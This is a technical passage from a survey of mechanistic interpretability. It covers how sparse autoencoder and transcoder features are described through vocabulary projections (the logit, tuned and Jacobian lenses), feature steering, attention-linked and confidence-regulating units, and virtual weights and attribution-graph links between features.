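For a feature that writes after the last layer, the projection covers the feature's whole effect on the output logits. Any earlier feature also affects the logits through the later attention heads and MLPs that read its output, and the projection omits these indirect effects.

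### Allowing for the layers above

The projection comes from the logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. The logit lens applies the final normalization and $W_U$ to the residual stream in the middle of the network, skipping the remaining layers, and produces a ranked list of tokens for each layer. Joseph Bloom and Johnny Lin suggested in 2024 applying the same operation to the decoder vectors of sparse autoencoder features. The method assumes that a direction has the same meaning in the middle of the network as at the end. This is a reasonable approximation in the last layers, which make comparatively few changes, but a poor one in early layers.

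The tuned lens, from 2023, replaces that assumption with a weaker one, that a fixed linear map can approximate the remaining layers. It trains a separate linear map for each layer so that the mapped vector, after unembedding, matches the model's final output distribution as closely as possible. But a map trained to predict the output will use anything in the vector that correlates with the output, whether or not the model uses it. Gurnee and colleagues found that when a model has to work out an unstated intermediate result, the tuned lens tends to skip it and list tokens for the final answer. This is a serious fault for describing a feature, because the feature may be responsible for the intermediate result and only loosely associated with the answer.

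Gurnee and colleagues propose a third method, the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table of sensitivities. Here, each of its entries is the amount by which one dimension of the final residual stream changes when one dimension of the stream at layer $\ell$ changes slightly. They compute this table by differentiating through the real network and average it:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right].$$

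The average runs over a thousand prompts, over positions $t$ where the change happens, and over all positions $t'$ from $t$ onward where it could have an effect. To read a vector $h_\ell$, they compute

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

The Jacobian lens is the same as the logit lens when $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix. Each row of $W_U J_\ell$ is a direction at layer $\ell$ that corresponds to one token. A feature's average link to that token is the dot product of this direction with the feature's decoder vector, $u_v\cdot J_\ell d_i$. For example, a feature might write along a direction that $W_U$ alone associates with "table", but that later layers usually turn into a direction for "lightning". The logit lens would then list "table" for the feature, while the Jacobian lens would list "lightning".

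Averaging separates a direction's general tendency from its use in a single context, but it also removes some real effects. A direction that raises a token's logit in half of all contexts and lowers it equally in the other half scores zero, and one that matters only in rare contexts scores close to zero. The Jacobian also describes small changes, so it may not predict the effect of ablating a large activation. Because the average includes later positions, it ties a direction to a token the model might produce at some point, not necessarily next. When Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, "orange" was the top token at "ook" in several layers. In the final layers, the top token was "edly", the next piece of "crookedly".

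Gurnee and colleagues tested these ties by changing the model's activations. In one experiment, they asked the model to think of a member of a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Just before the answer, "Soccer" ranked high in the lens. They swapped the activations' components along the "Soccer" and "Rugby" directions, left everything else unchanged, and the model answered "Rugby". Across fourteen categories, such swaps moved the new item into the model's five most likely answers in 88 percent of trials.

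Part of this follows from how they built the lens, since they chose the directions for their effect on output, so a further comparison is more informative. They recorded the model's activations on prompts of the form "Tell me about" a concept, subtracted the average over other concepts, and split each resulting vector into a combination of sixteen token directions and a remainder. The token combination contained only about 6 or 7 percent of the vector's variance, but it succeeded in 59 percent of trials when used in the same exchange. The remainder, rescaled to the same size, succeeded in 5 percent, and its effect fell to zero when they held the token directions at their original values throughout the network. Most of what the model represents about a concept therefore has little direct influence on which word it names, and the small part that does have direct influence is easy to describe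 in tokens.

Describing a feature as a combination of tokens is informative only if the combination uses few tokens. The vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so the token directions can span the entire space, and almost any vector is some combination of them. Gurnee and colleagues allow at most about 25 token directions, roughly the number they found active at one time. With that limit, the combination never accounts for more than 10 percent of the variance in the activations. Only a small fraction of the sparse autoencoder features they examined have decoder vectors that line up with these combinations. The rest are mostly low-level features for syntax and bookkeeping.

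The lens also misses information that the model is using. When a passage called for a verb in the past tense, the model continued it correctly, but "past" appeared in the lens only if the question before the passage asked when the events took place. In the basic method, each direction belongs to a single token, so a concept that takes several tokens to write has no direction of its own. In roughly the first third of the network, the lists are mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues leave open whether those layers contain nothing that can be put into words or the lens just can't find it.

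### Descriptions from both sides

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, compared three ways of describing a feature. MaxAct collects the texts that activate the feature most strongly. VocabProj projects the feature's decoder vector through $W_U$ and takes the 50 highest and 50 lowest tokens. TokenChange runs the model on 32 short random texts, sets the feature to a high value, and lists the tokens whose logits change most on average. For each method, they had GPT-4o mini summarize the results in a sentence or two. They also combined the methods by giving it all the results at once.

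They scored every description twice. For the input test, another language model read the description and wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The description passed if the first five activated the feature more on average. A useless description can pass less than half the time, because a feature that activates on none of the ten sentences counts as a failure. For the output test, they amplified the feature while the model containing it continued short openings such as "I think", and did the same for two randomly chosen features. A judge model then had to pick which of the three sets of texts fitted the description, so a random guess would be right a third of the time.

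The percentages of descriptions that passed are as follows, with the input test first and the output test second.

| Method | Gemma 2 2B, residual stream | Gemma 2 2B, MLP | Llama-3.1-8B, residual stream | Llama-3.1-8B Instruct, neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxAct | 56.6 / 49.2 | 50.4 / 35.1 | 30.3 / 71.8 | 85.6 / 36.9 |
| VocabProj | 50.1 / 56.5 | 20.9 / 37.2 | 18.2 / 64.2 | 71.2 / 45.8 |
| TokenChange | 44.7 / 54.9 | 22.3 / 40.3 | 21.4 / 72.0 | 74.0 / 43.8 |
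| All material combined | 66.6 / 64.9 | 55.7 / 48.7 | 36.0 / 71.2 | 86.2 / 41.8 |

Gur-Arieh and colleagues conclude that MaxAct does better on the input test and the two output methods do better on the output test. The first claim holds everywhere, but the second has an exception in the residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B, where MaxAct beats VocabProj by more than seven points on the output test and ties with TokenChange. For the MLP features of Gemma 2, descriptions based on activating texts were right about the output 35 percent of the time, hardly better than guessing.

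The scores are for the prose summaries, not the token lists. Some of the failures may come from trying to find one theme in a list, which a relational description doesn't have to do because it can use the list as is. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also point out that any token-based description will struggle with features that words don't naturally express, such as one that tracks position in the text.

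In an appendix they also tested the input-side projection, which uses the encoder vector and $W_E$. On the input test, where it should have an advantage, it did worse than the decoder vector with $W_U$. The pass rates were 16 versus 27 percent for 64 features of Llama-3.1-8B, and 21 versus 29 percent for 24 features of GPT-2 small. The samples are so small that the differences could be chance. But the weaker result makes sense, because the projection onto embeddings suits the earliest layers, while the sample took features from every layer, and in most layers a feature mainly reads what earlier layers have added.

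The researchers compared the input (MaxAct) and output (VocabProj) descriptions of 100 Gemma 2 2B features by hand, half from the MLPs and half from the residual stream. The two descriptions were similar for 41 percent of the features. For 23 percent, the output description was a more general version of the input description, as with a feature that responds to mentions of bird species and promotes words about birdwatching. For another 23 percent, the descriptions covered different but complementary aspects of the feature, and for 13 percent they had no clear relation. These figures probably overstate agreement, because the comparison used only descriptions that had passed both tests.

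The best argument for describing both a feature's inputs and its outputs comes from cases where the two descriptions fit together. One feature responds mainly to text about business and competition and promotes the word "war". It would be hard to guess either fact from the other, but together they make sense of a feature that helps to produce "trade war" and "bidding war". Separately, six graduate students rated descriptions of 100 features for how well they matched the activating texts and the steered output. Their ratings followed the same pattern as the automatic tests, with the combined descriptions best on both. VocabProj did a little worse on output than the automatic test would suggest, which Gur-Arieh and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of noticing small changes across many texts.

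A feature's output tokens can also help find input tokens that activate it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues studied 1,850 features of Gemma 2 2B that had never been active in a large sample of text, and wrote prompts for them based on their output descriptions and token lists. The prompts activated 62 percent of the residual-stream features and 9 percent of the MLP features. In nearly three quarters of the successful cases, a start-of-text marker followed by one token was enough. Each feature got up to 1,600 attempts, so we would need a run with random tokens to tell how much the lists contributed. Even so, a feature that seems to have no input endpoint may have one that the sample of text didn't contain.

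### Features that read tokens and features that promote them

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, asked whether the same feature tends to have both kinds of tie. They began with the 20 tokens that rank highest when the feature's decoder vector goes through the logit lens. Their input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that are on this list. For the output score, they gave the model the neutral opening "In my experience," and raised the feature's activation by a large amount. They then looked up the best-placed token from the list in the model's output. If it has rank $r$ and probability $p$ in a vocabulary of size $|V|$, the model's score is

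$$P = \Big(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\Big)\,p,$$

and the feature's output score is the value of $P$ with the intervention minus its value without.

Most of the 2,600 features in Gemma 2 2B and 4,200 in Gemma 2 9B had either a high input score or a high output score with the other near zero, or had low values for both. High input scores were typical of early layers and high output scores of late ones. A feature in layer 8 that responds to the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero. A feature in layer 22 whose token list consists of forms of "hair" had an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81. When the "hair" feature was set to a suitable strength, the model wrote a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

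Raising the "primary" feature had no useful effect at moderate strength, and at high strength it made the model repeat "school". The logit lens lists forms of "primary" for this feature, so it gives the wrong output endpoint. The later layers seem to have responded to the feature's output as they would to the word itself, by predicting what usually follows it. Arad and colleagues found something similar in features with high values on both scores. Steering with one feature whose top token was "contact" repeatedly produced "lenses".

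The input score compares the tokens that activate a feature with the tokens that its *decoder* vector resembles. It does not measure the encoder vector, so a high value means that the feature writes back roughly what it read. A feature that responds reliably to "thunder" and promotes "lightning" would score zero on input, even though it has a clear input endpoint. The finding that the two scores are rarely high together is therefore weaker than it sounds. It shows that features that repeat a token seldom also make the model output that token, but a feature could still have clear and different endpoints on its two sides. The choice of model also matters, because Gemma 2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. This is probably why the logit lens gives sensible lists even in the first two layers, where it in effect compares decoder vectors with embeddings.

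The output score helps select features for steering. Steered texts contained on average 0.5 to 0.6 tokens from a feature's list when Arad and colleagues used all features, and 1.1 to 1.4 when they kept only those with output scores above 0.9. Removing the same number of features at random made no significant difference. On AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, they report a two- to threefold improvement in sparse autoencoders over the benchmark's published scores, but their own run without selection already exceeded those scores. Compared with that run, selection raised the score from 0.293 to 0.546 in layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and from 0.387 to 0.470 in layer 31.

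### Testing what a feature reads and what it writes

Suppose the two projections suggest that a feature activates on "thunder" and promotes "lightning". Ablating a feature can test only its effect on the output, so here it can test only whether the feature promotes "lightning". To test whether the feature activates on "thunder", we have to replace that word with another and check the feature's activation. The replacement will probably lower the logit of "lightning" too, but this is poor evidence about the feature, because the new word also changes many other features.

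To separate the feature's contribution from that of other parts of the network, the researcher can replace the word while holding the feature at its original activation. If the logit of "lightning" stays near its old value, the feature accounts for most of the connection between the two words on this prompt. If the logit falls as far as before, the connection runs mainly through other parts of the network. Gurnee and colleagues used similar reasoning when they held the token directions fixed and saw the remainder's effect disappear.

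Both tests measure total effects, while the projections measure only direct ones. When "drum" replaces "thunder", the feature's activation may drop because its encoder vector matches the embedding of "thunder", or because an earlier feature responds to "thunder" and contributes to this feature's input. We can use the weights to tell which, since the terms in the sum are known. In the example of the storm that beat like a drum, the embedding of "drum" contributed 1 to the feature's input and the lower layers contributed 2, so two thirds of the input came from context. Ablation is ambiguous in the same way on the output side. If ablating a feature lowers a token's logit but the feature's projection onto $W_U$ doesn't include that token, a later component must be responsible.

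The size of an intervention also affects the result. Ablation keeps the feature within its normal range, but it only works on prompts where the feature is active. Amplification works on any prompt and can make a faint effect visible, but it can also push the model into states that ordinary text never produces. For example, when Arad and colleagues amplified the "hair" feature too much, the model wrote only "hair".

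## Features with no direct tie to any token

Projecting a feature onto the vocabulary always gives a ranked list of tokens, even if the feature is unrelated to them or is just a random direction. To find features with no direct tie to any token, researchers therefore need a test that distinguishes meaningful lists from arbitrary ones. Liu and Deng built such a test and applied it to sparse autoencoder features in every layer of Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama-3.1-8B.

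### A test for coherent token lists

The test computes three measures from the feature's scores for all tokens. These scores come either from the encoder vector and $W_E$ or from the decoder vector and $W_U$.

Levenshtein similarity measures how alike the ten highest-scoring tokens are in spelling. For two tokens, it is one minus the number of single-character edits that turn one into the other, divided by the length of the longer one. "Run" and "runs" score 1 − ¼ = 0.75. Cosine similarity compares the embeddings of the same ten tokens, so it can be high for "ice" and "cold". Both measures are averages over all pairs. The third measure is the entropy of the 100 highest scores after a softmax,

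$$H = -\sum_{v} p_v \ln p_v,$$

which is zero if one token takes all the weight and $\ln 100 \approx 4.605$ if all 100 are equal. A feature has a coherent cluster if both similarities are high enough and the entropy is low enough.

One feature in layer 27 of Gemma 2 9B passes the test with "freezer", "ice", "chilled" and "frozen". Another passes with "Ex", "ex", "EX" and "exh", which are spelled similarly but share hardly any meaning. The test can also reject a good list, such as the names of the planets, which belong together but may fail solely because of their spelling.

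None of the measures has a natural cutoff. For output tokens, Liu and Deng used the median of each measure in the layer two thirds of the way through the model, and for input tokens they used the medians of an early layer. Half the features in the chosen layer therefore pass each measure, and at most half can pass all three. The average share of features with a coherent output cluster was 24.01 percent in Gemma 2 2B and 25.62 percent in Gemma 2 9B, but it depends heavily on the cutoffs. When Liu and Deng moved them from the 25th to the 75th percentile, the average fell from about 50 to 10 percent in both Gemma models, and from 33 to 7 percent in Llama. Each model also has its own cutoffs, so these shares are weak evidence of which model has more such features.

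The trend with depth is more reliable. For output tokens, the ranking of layers by their share of coherent features hardly changed across the range of cutoffs, with rank correlations of at least 0.95. For input tokens, the correlation fell as low as 0.72. The entropy measure is also less convincing for input tokens, because its cutoffs lie between 4.598 and 4.605, where the distribution is almost flat.

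Liu and Deng checked the test against another language model. They gave the model only a feature's top five tokens and had it classify whether the tokens had one coherent meaning. The results matched for about nine features in ten. However, the sample contained only features that had passed all three measures or failed all three, which left out the difficult cases.

### Depth and tied embeddings

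In Llama-3.1-8B, the share of features with input ties falls with depth, while the share with output ties rises. The two shares cross at layer 11 of 32, where fewer than 1 percent of features pass either test. In the Gemma models, both shares fall and then rise with depth.

Gemma's shared embedding matrix probably explains the difference. The encoder and decoder vectors of Gemma's features also point in similar directions, with an average cosine of about 0.8 in the 9B model. An early feature that reads a token's embedding and writes back something similar will get a coherent list of tokens from both projections. The left side of the U is therefore poor evidence that early features help choose the next token. Llama has separate matrices, and its encoder and decoder vectors are much less similar, so its results show more clearly where each kind of tie occurs.

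### Ablating features with coherent lists

Liu and Deng tested the output lists by ablation in eight layers of Gemma 2 9B and eight of Llama. In each layer they chose up to 100 features with coherent lists, ran the model on the text that most activated each one, and stopped at the token where the activation peaked. They then set the feature to zero and measured the change in the logit of its top token. For comparison, they ablated a feature from the same layer that had failed all three measures, had a decoder vector of nearly the same length, and was active at the same position.

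The feature with the coherent list changed the logit more in 88 to 100 percent of pairs, depending on the layer. Its median effect was between 0.8 and 7.1, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the other feature. This is good evidence that the lists identify tokens the features affect.

The ablation comparison is weaker evidence that features without coherent lists have little effect on the output. The measured token came from the list of the feature that had a coherent one, so there was no particular reason to expect the other feature to affect it. The feature with the coherent list was also at its peak activation, while the other only had to be active. Ablation removes $z_i d_i$, so even with the lengths of $d_i$ matched, the two removals could differ greatly in size because the activations $z_i$ were not. Liu and Deng also report that ablating features with coherent lists changes the whole output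 distribution much more, but that comparison has the same imbalance.

### Features that redirect attention

Some features affect the output by changing where a later attention head gets its information. Suppose feature $i$ is active at the current position and feature $j$ at an earlier one. If we ignore normalization, this pair contributes

$$z_i z_j\, s_{ij}, \qquad s_{ij} = \frac{(W_Q d_i)\cdot(W_K d_j)}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}},$$

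to the head's score for the earlier position, where $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are the matrices that produce its queries and keys, and $d_{\text{head}}$ is their number of dimensions. For example, let $s_{ij} = 1.5$, $z_i = 2$ and $z_j = 1$, so that the contribution is 3. If the head is choosing between two positions with otherwise equal scores, the weight on the position with feature $j$ goes from 50 to 95 percent.

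Liu and Deng computed $s_{ij}$ for all pairs of features and every head in the next layer, then applied a softmax as if each feature were attending to all the others. They call a feature a query specialist if, in at least one head, more than 95 percent of its attention goes to ten features. A key hub is a feature that receives, on average, more than 25 percent of the attention of the ten features that attend to it most. The table gives the average percentage of features per layer that meet each criterion.

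| Model | Coherent input tokens | Coherent output tokens | Query specialist | Key hub |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 24.7 | 24.0 | 39.5 | 2.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 25.2 | 25.6 | 53.8 | 6.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.9 | 20.8 | 9.8 | 0.9 |

The attention shares also depend on the thresholds, and they come from an artificial competition among tens of thousands of features, while only a few hundred might be active in a real run. Interventions on real text are therefore more informative. Removing a query specialist changed the attention weights at its position more than removing a comparison feature did, with median ratios between 43 and 2,161 across layers. For key hubs, Liu and Deng measured the average attention from later positions to the hub's position. The ratios were between 9 and 37, but the absolute change was usually only about a tenth of a percentage point. These comparisons again matched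 the length of the decoder vector but not the activation.

Some features are both attention features and token features. In Gemma, features without coherent output tokens tend to have stronger attention scores than features with them, but the two distributions overlap widely. In Llama's early layers, features that recognize tokens can have the stronger scores, perhaps because later positions use the information they provide. Liu and Deng looked only at the next layer, so a feature that passes neither attention test may still affect attention in later layers.

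A description of an attention link has to mention at least two features and a head, such as "when $f_i$ is active at the current position, the head attends more to positions where $f_j$ is active." Raising $f_i$ has no effect through this link if $f_j$ is absent. When $f_j$ is present, the effect on the output still depends on what the head copies from that position. A method that holds attention weights fixed misses this kind of link.

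### Units that change the model's confidence

A unit can also have a large effect on the output without favouring any token. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied "entropy neurons", which are neurons in the last MLP layer that have large output weights but barely affect the logits directly. These neurons write into directions that $W_U$ maps to nearly zero. GPT-2 Small has about a dozen such directions among its 768 dimensions.

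The neurons act through the final normalization. If a neuron with activation $n$ and output weights $w$ adds $nw$ to the residual stream $h$, and $W_U w$ is close to zero, the logits are approximately

$$\frac{W_U(h+nw)}{s(h+nw)} \approx \frac{W_U h}{s(h+nw)}.$$

The neuron disappears from the numerator, but it can still increase the divisor $s$ and shrink all the logits. Suppose "lightning" has a logit of 3 and "sunny" a logit of 1, so the odds favor "lightning" by about 7.4 to 1. Doubling $s$ halves both logits, and the odds drop to about 2.7 to 1. "Lightning" is still the more likely token, but the prediction is less confident.

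To test this, Stolfo and colleagues set six entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small to their average activations. They measured the change in the model's prediction error twice, once letting $s$ change and once holding it fixed. Fixing $s$ removed most of the effect for some of the six neurons, but made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons.

One of these neurons becomes more active when a passage repeats. Preventing its activation from rising above its earlier average reduced the entropy of the model's predictions by up to 70 percent, so the neuron normally keeps the model from assigning too much probability to further repetition. Disabling attention heads that detect repeated text lowered the neuron's activation. A description of what activates this neuron therefore has to refer to other parts of the network.

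Later work supports this account. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, replaced the changing divisor in GPT-2 models with a constant and briefly trained the models to adjust. Setting the three strongest entropy neurons to their average activations affected prediction error in the original GPT-2 Medium but not in the modified version. The effect also shrank in a control model that had the extra training but kept its normalization, so training may explain part of the change. The paper also found that holding $s$ fixed causes errors for ordinary components. In GPT-2 Small, estimates of the attention heads' direct effects on the correct token's logit were off by about half the size of the average true effect.

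Sparse autoencoders find similar features. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) looked for features in the last layer of Gemma 2 2B that align with the ten directions that have the least effect on the logits through $W_U$. Only 0.4 percent of features aligned strongly with these directions, and their output lists were mostly tokens that had rarely occurred in training. Ablating one pair of these features lowered the entropy of the output, but by much less when the researchers held the normalization fixed. Other features in this group had almost no effect on entropy, and their function is unknown.

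### Vectors that refer without carrying content

To understand "Ann lives in Rome and Ben lives in Oslo", a model has to represent who lives where, and a list of the people and cities isn't enough. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, describe a mechanism that Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt reported in 2023. Part of the vector at each position works as an identifier, and the model treats two positions as belonging together if their identifiers are similar:

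$$A_{\text{id}}\,t_1 \approx A_{\text{id}}\,t_2,$$

where $t_1$ and $t_2$ are the vectors at the two positions and $A_{\text{id}}$ is a matrix that picks out the identifier. "Ann" and "Rome" would share one identifier, and "Ben" and "Oslo" another. Exchanging the two identifiers everywhere would leave the same people in the same cities.

The identifier contains nothing about Ann or Rome. Wattenberg and Viégas point out that identifiers could be practically random from one text to the next, as long as different identifiers are far apart. A dictionary that looks for recurring directions might then miss them. Wattenberg and Viégas present this as a conjecture and call for experiments on how widely models use the mechanism.

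Sun and colleagues found features in the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B whose meaning may depend on the text. One pair with nearly opposite directions seemed to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. The researchers steered the model toward one feature or the other and had a language model judge which feature's activating passages the continuation resembled. For the eleven best-scoring pairs, the judge was undecided in 2 to 5 percent of cases when the passages came from the same text, and in 53 to 80 percent when they came from other texts. This supports the idea that the features' meaning varies by text, but Sun and colleagues can't rule out that each feature has one fixed, very abstract meaning, and they say the results don't prove a binding mechanism.

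### Which features need other features

Some features without a coherent token list can still be described without referring to other features. Stolfo and colleagues found neurons that raise or lower every token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency. The top ten tokens for such a neuron could look random, but one sentence about the logits describes its direct effect. An entropy neuron's effect on the output is also easy to state. On the input side, Sun and colleagues found features that track the distance from the start of a sentence, a paragraph or the whole text, which anyone can check by counting tokens.

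Attention features have to be described in terms of other features, because their effects depend on what is active at the positions a head can attend to. The same is true of features that respond mainly to the output of earlier features and act mainly through later ones. This second kind may be very common in the middle layers. At layer 11 of Llama-3.1-8B, at least 98 percent of features have no coherent list of tokens on either the input or the output side by Liu and Deng's criteria, although some could still have a describable link to the text or the logits that the test misses.

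Binding vectors are the hardest features to describe in terms of tokens. In a single text, researchers can describe an identifier by the tokens at the positions that share it. If the model reassigns identifiers in the next text, that description no longer applies, and only the rule for matching identifiers stays the same.

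## Measuring the link between two features

Researchers who describe a feature by its links to other features can measure those links from weights alone, from a single prompt, or as an average over a large sample of text. The choice of method can change which links appear strong, and even whether a link appears at all.

### Virtual weights

Take a transcoder feature $i$ and a feature $j$ in a later layer, both active at the same token position. Feature $i$ adds $z_i d_i$ to the residual stream, so its contribution to the dot product of the stream with feature $j$'s encoder vector $w_j$ is

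$$w_j\cdot(z_i d_i) = z_i\,(d_i\cdot w_j) = z_i V_{ij}.$$

The virtual weight from $i$ to $j$ is $V_{ij} = d_i\cdot w_j$. It is called "virtual" because it acts like the weight between two neurons in neighbouring layers but is not a parameter of the model. Normalization divides the term by a number that depends on the input, as it does for logits. Replacing $d_i$ with a token's embedding gives the earlier input score, and replacing $w_j$ with a row of $W_U$ gives the output score, so all the links in a description can have the same form.

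For example, the invented feature that responds to "thunder" has the decoder vector (0, 1, 2) and an activation of 1.5. If a later feature has the encoder vector (1, −1, 1), the virtual weight is 0 − 1 + 2 = 1, so the "thunder" feature adds 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 to the later feature's input by this route.

A cross-layer transcoder feature writes to several layers, so its virtual weight to feature $j$ uses the sum of the decoder vectors it writes before $j$ reads the stream. This makes descriptions simpler, but a direct link between two such features may not be direct in the real model. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows in a toy model that these dictionaries can replace a multi-step computation with a sum of single steps.

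A virtual weight is also only as accurate as the two vectors used to compute it. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, tested the accuracy of such vectors on a small language model in which only 8 of each layer's 8,192 neurons can be active on a token, so that the true vectors are known. They trained a transcoder on one layer and compared each neuron's output vector with the transcoder's closest decoder vector. The average cosine was 0.71, against 0.47 for a sparse autoencoder. At a cosine of 0.71, half of the decoder vector's squared length lies in directions that the real neuron doesn't write to, and any later feature that reads those directions will appear to have a link that doesn't exist.

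### Links on a single prompt

Virtual weights only cover links within one token position. To reach a later position, a feature's output has to pass through an attention head. If $M_h$ is the product of the head's output and value matrices, and $\alpha$ is the attention weight from the later position to the earlier one, this route contributes

$$z_i\,\alpha\,(M_h d_i)\cdot w_j.$$

Suppose $(M_h d_i)\cdot w_j$ is 2.5 and the "thunder" feature again has an activation of 1.5. With an attention weight of 0.8, the contribution is 3. On another prompt, the head's attention weight on "thunder" might be only 0.2, and the contribution would be 0.75, even though the features and the head are the same.

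Ameisen and colleagues combine all such routes in the edges of their attribution graphs. For a feature that writes to one layer, the edge from $i$ to $j$ is

$$A_{i\to j} = z_i\,(J d_i)\cdot w_j.$$

$J$ is a Jacobian, like the table of sensitivities in the Jacobian lens, but it is computed for a single prompt, with the attention patterns, normalization divisors and MLP outputs held fixed at their values on that prompt. The remaining computation is linear, so $J$ is a sum over routes, with a factor of $\alpha M_h$ for every head on the route. A cross-layer feature has one such sum for each layer it writes to.

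Ameisen and colleagues distinguish three kinds of influence. Residual-direct influence stays in the residual stream and equals the activation times the virtual weight. Attention-direct influence passes through one or more heads but no other feature. An edge is the sum of these two. Indirect influence passes through at least one other feature, so it appears in the graph as a path of several edges.

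Because everything else is constant, a feature's input before its threshold is exactly the sum of its incoming edges. These edges come from token embeddings, other active features, and error nodes, which represent what the dictionary didn't capture. A researcher can therefore calculate what share of a feature's input came from each source on that prompt. The edges don't include a feature's influence on where the heads attend.

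Residual-direct links can be misleading without the attention-direct ones. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* gives an example from a one-layer transformer. One feature is strongly active only on newline tokens, but its virtual weight from the newline token is small. Its largest positive virtual weights come from positions in the text, as if it were tracking position. Positions also affect the feature through the attention heads, and this contribution nearly cancels the direct one, so the total is roughly constant across positions.

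### Interference

A dictionary with millions of features has trillions of pairs, so some virtual weights will be large by chance, as with the untrained embeddings. Among a trillion pairs of random unit vectors in 2,500 dimensions, the largest dot product would be about 0.14, seven times the typical size. Researchers call these chance links interference.

A large virtual weight has no effect if the two features are never active together. For example, a strong link between a feature for French legal terms and one for indentation in Java code would do nothing on ordinary text. Ameisen and colleagues saw something like this when they listed the largest virtual weights of a "Say a game name" feature in their 18-layer model. The list included another "Say a game name" feature and one for ultimate frisbee, but many of the other features were hard to interpret or had no clear connection to games.

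They then checked the links of 1,000 features on about 150 million tokens of text. Even among the top one in a million positive weights, a significant proportion connected features that were never active together. They treat this as only suggestive, since the features might be active together outside the sample. The test is even weaker for strong negative weights, because the link itself may prevent the second feature from activating.

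The one-layer model provides more direct evidence, because the researchers could measure how individual weights affect its prediction error. When the model spells out "ACETYLCHOLINE", it has to predict "E" after the token "IN". The largest virtual weight from "IN" is to the logit for "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Whenever this weight affects the output, it makes the prediction worse. Other contributions usually outweigh it, which limits the harm.

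The researchers found helpful and harmful weights at every size, so discarding small weights doesn't solve the problem. The largest weights were useful and easy to interpret for one feature that responds to Chinese text, but they pointed to Arabic script for a feature that responds mainly to French word endings. In *Circuit Insights*, Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) assume that a virtual weight is meaningful only if it is much larger than the others. Filtering weights this way may remove a lot of interference, but results from the one-layer model suggest that it will also discard useful links and keep some bad ones.

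Sorting weights by their effect on the output works better. The researchers estimated how much the model's predictions would change without each weight, averaged over the training text. Removing the 70 percent of weights with the least effect raised the prediction error by only 0.01 nats, and removing 85 percent raised it by 0.1 nats. However, the model has about 331 million virtual weights, compared with 2.9 million real parameters, so even the remaining 15 percent is far too many to read.

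### Weighting links by co-activation

Ameisen and colleagues use a cheaper correction based on how active the two features are at the same time. Their target-weighted expected residual attribution, or TWERA, is

$$V^{\text{TWERA}}_{ij} = V_{ij}\,\frac{\mathbb{E}[z_i z_j]}{\mathbb{E}[z_j]},$$

where the averages run over the tokens in a sample of text. The fraction is the average activation of the source feature $i$, counting each token in proportion to the activation of the target feature $j$. TWERA is therefore the average residual-direct contribution to the target when the target is active.

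Suppose the source has activations 5, 0, 1 and 5 on four tokens, and the target has 0, 0, 1 and 3. The fraction is (1 × 1 + 5 × 3) / (1 + 3) = 4. The first token doesn't count, because the target is inactive there. If the virtual weight is 0.3, the corrected link is 1.2. A link between features that are never active together becomes zero, whatever its virtual weight.

| Link | Virtual weight | Co-activation ratio | TWERA |
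|---|---|---|---|
| Never active together | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Often active together | 0.3 | 4 | 1.2 |

When Ameisen and colleagues sorted the links of the "Say a game name" feature by TWERA, many more of the top links made sense. The frisbee feature and the other game feature stayed on the list, while many unrelated features dropped out.

The correction has its own problems. Many links with high TWERA values have extremely small virtual weights, so the correction does more than remove interference. A feature that is strongly active on nearly every token has a high ratio with every target, and could top many lists for that reason alone. Golimblevskaia and colleagues point out that the values also depend on the text. Without the fourth token in the example, the ratio would be 1 and the corrected link would fall from 1.2 to 0.3.

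Inhibition is a more serious problem, because a correction based on co-activation could hide it. If a virtual weight of −5 turns the target off whenever the source is active, the two are never active together, and TWERA is zero. The link then looks like interference, even though it may be the source's most important effect. Ameisen and colleagues found this kind of inhibition in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where features for familiar people and things suppress features for being unable to answer.

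Another option is to study a narrow set of inputs. For two-digit addition, Ameisen and colleagues kept only features that were active on at least 10 of 10,000 sums. Most of the virtual weights between these features were easy to interpret. For instance, features for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 had positive virtual weights to features for sums ending in 5. This works because the remaining features are all used in the same task, but the resulting description covers only that task.

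### Which relation a description uses

The second clause in the four-node example, "$f_1$ activates $f_2$", could mean several things, depending on how we measure the link. Measured from the weights, it means that $f_1$, if active, pushes $f_2$ up at the same position. An edge in an attribution graph means that $f_1$ pushed $f_2$ up on a particular prompt, and an average means that it tends to do so in a certain kind of text. A pair of features can meet one of these definitions and fail another. Both links in the table would do so if "activates" required a value of at least 1.

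The description therefore has to specify which relation it uses. Virtual weights are the same for every input, but they include interference. An interference link is a fact about the features and could help distinguish one from another, but it isn't part of what they do in the model. An average over a sample of text is closer to the feature's role in the model, but the description then has to name the sample. Lewis's standard allows this, since people can understand "English Wikipedia" without any theory of the model. But two researchers who use different samples could write different, correct descriptions of the same feature.

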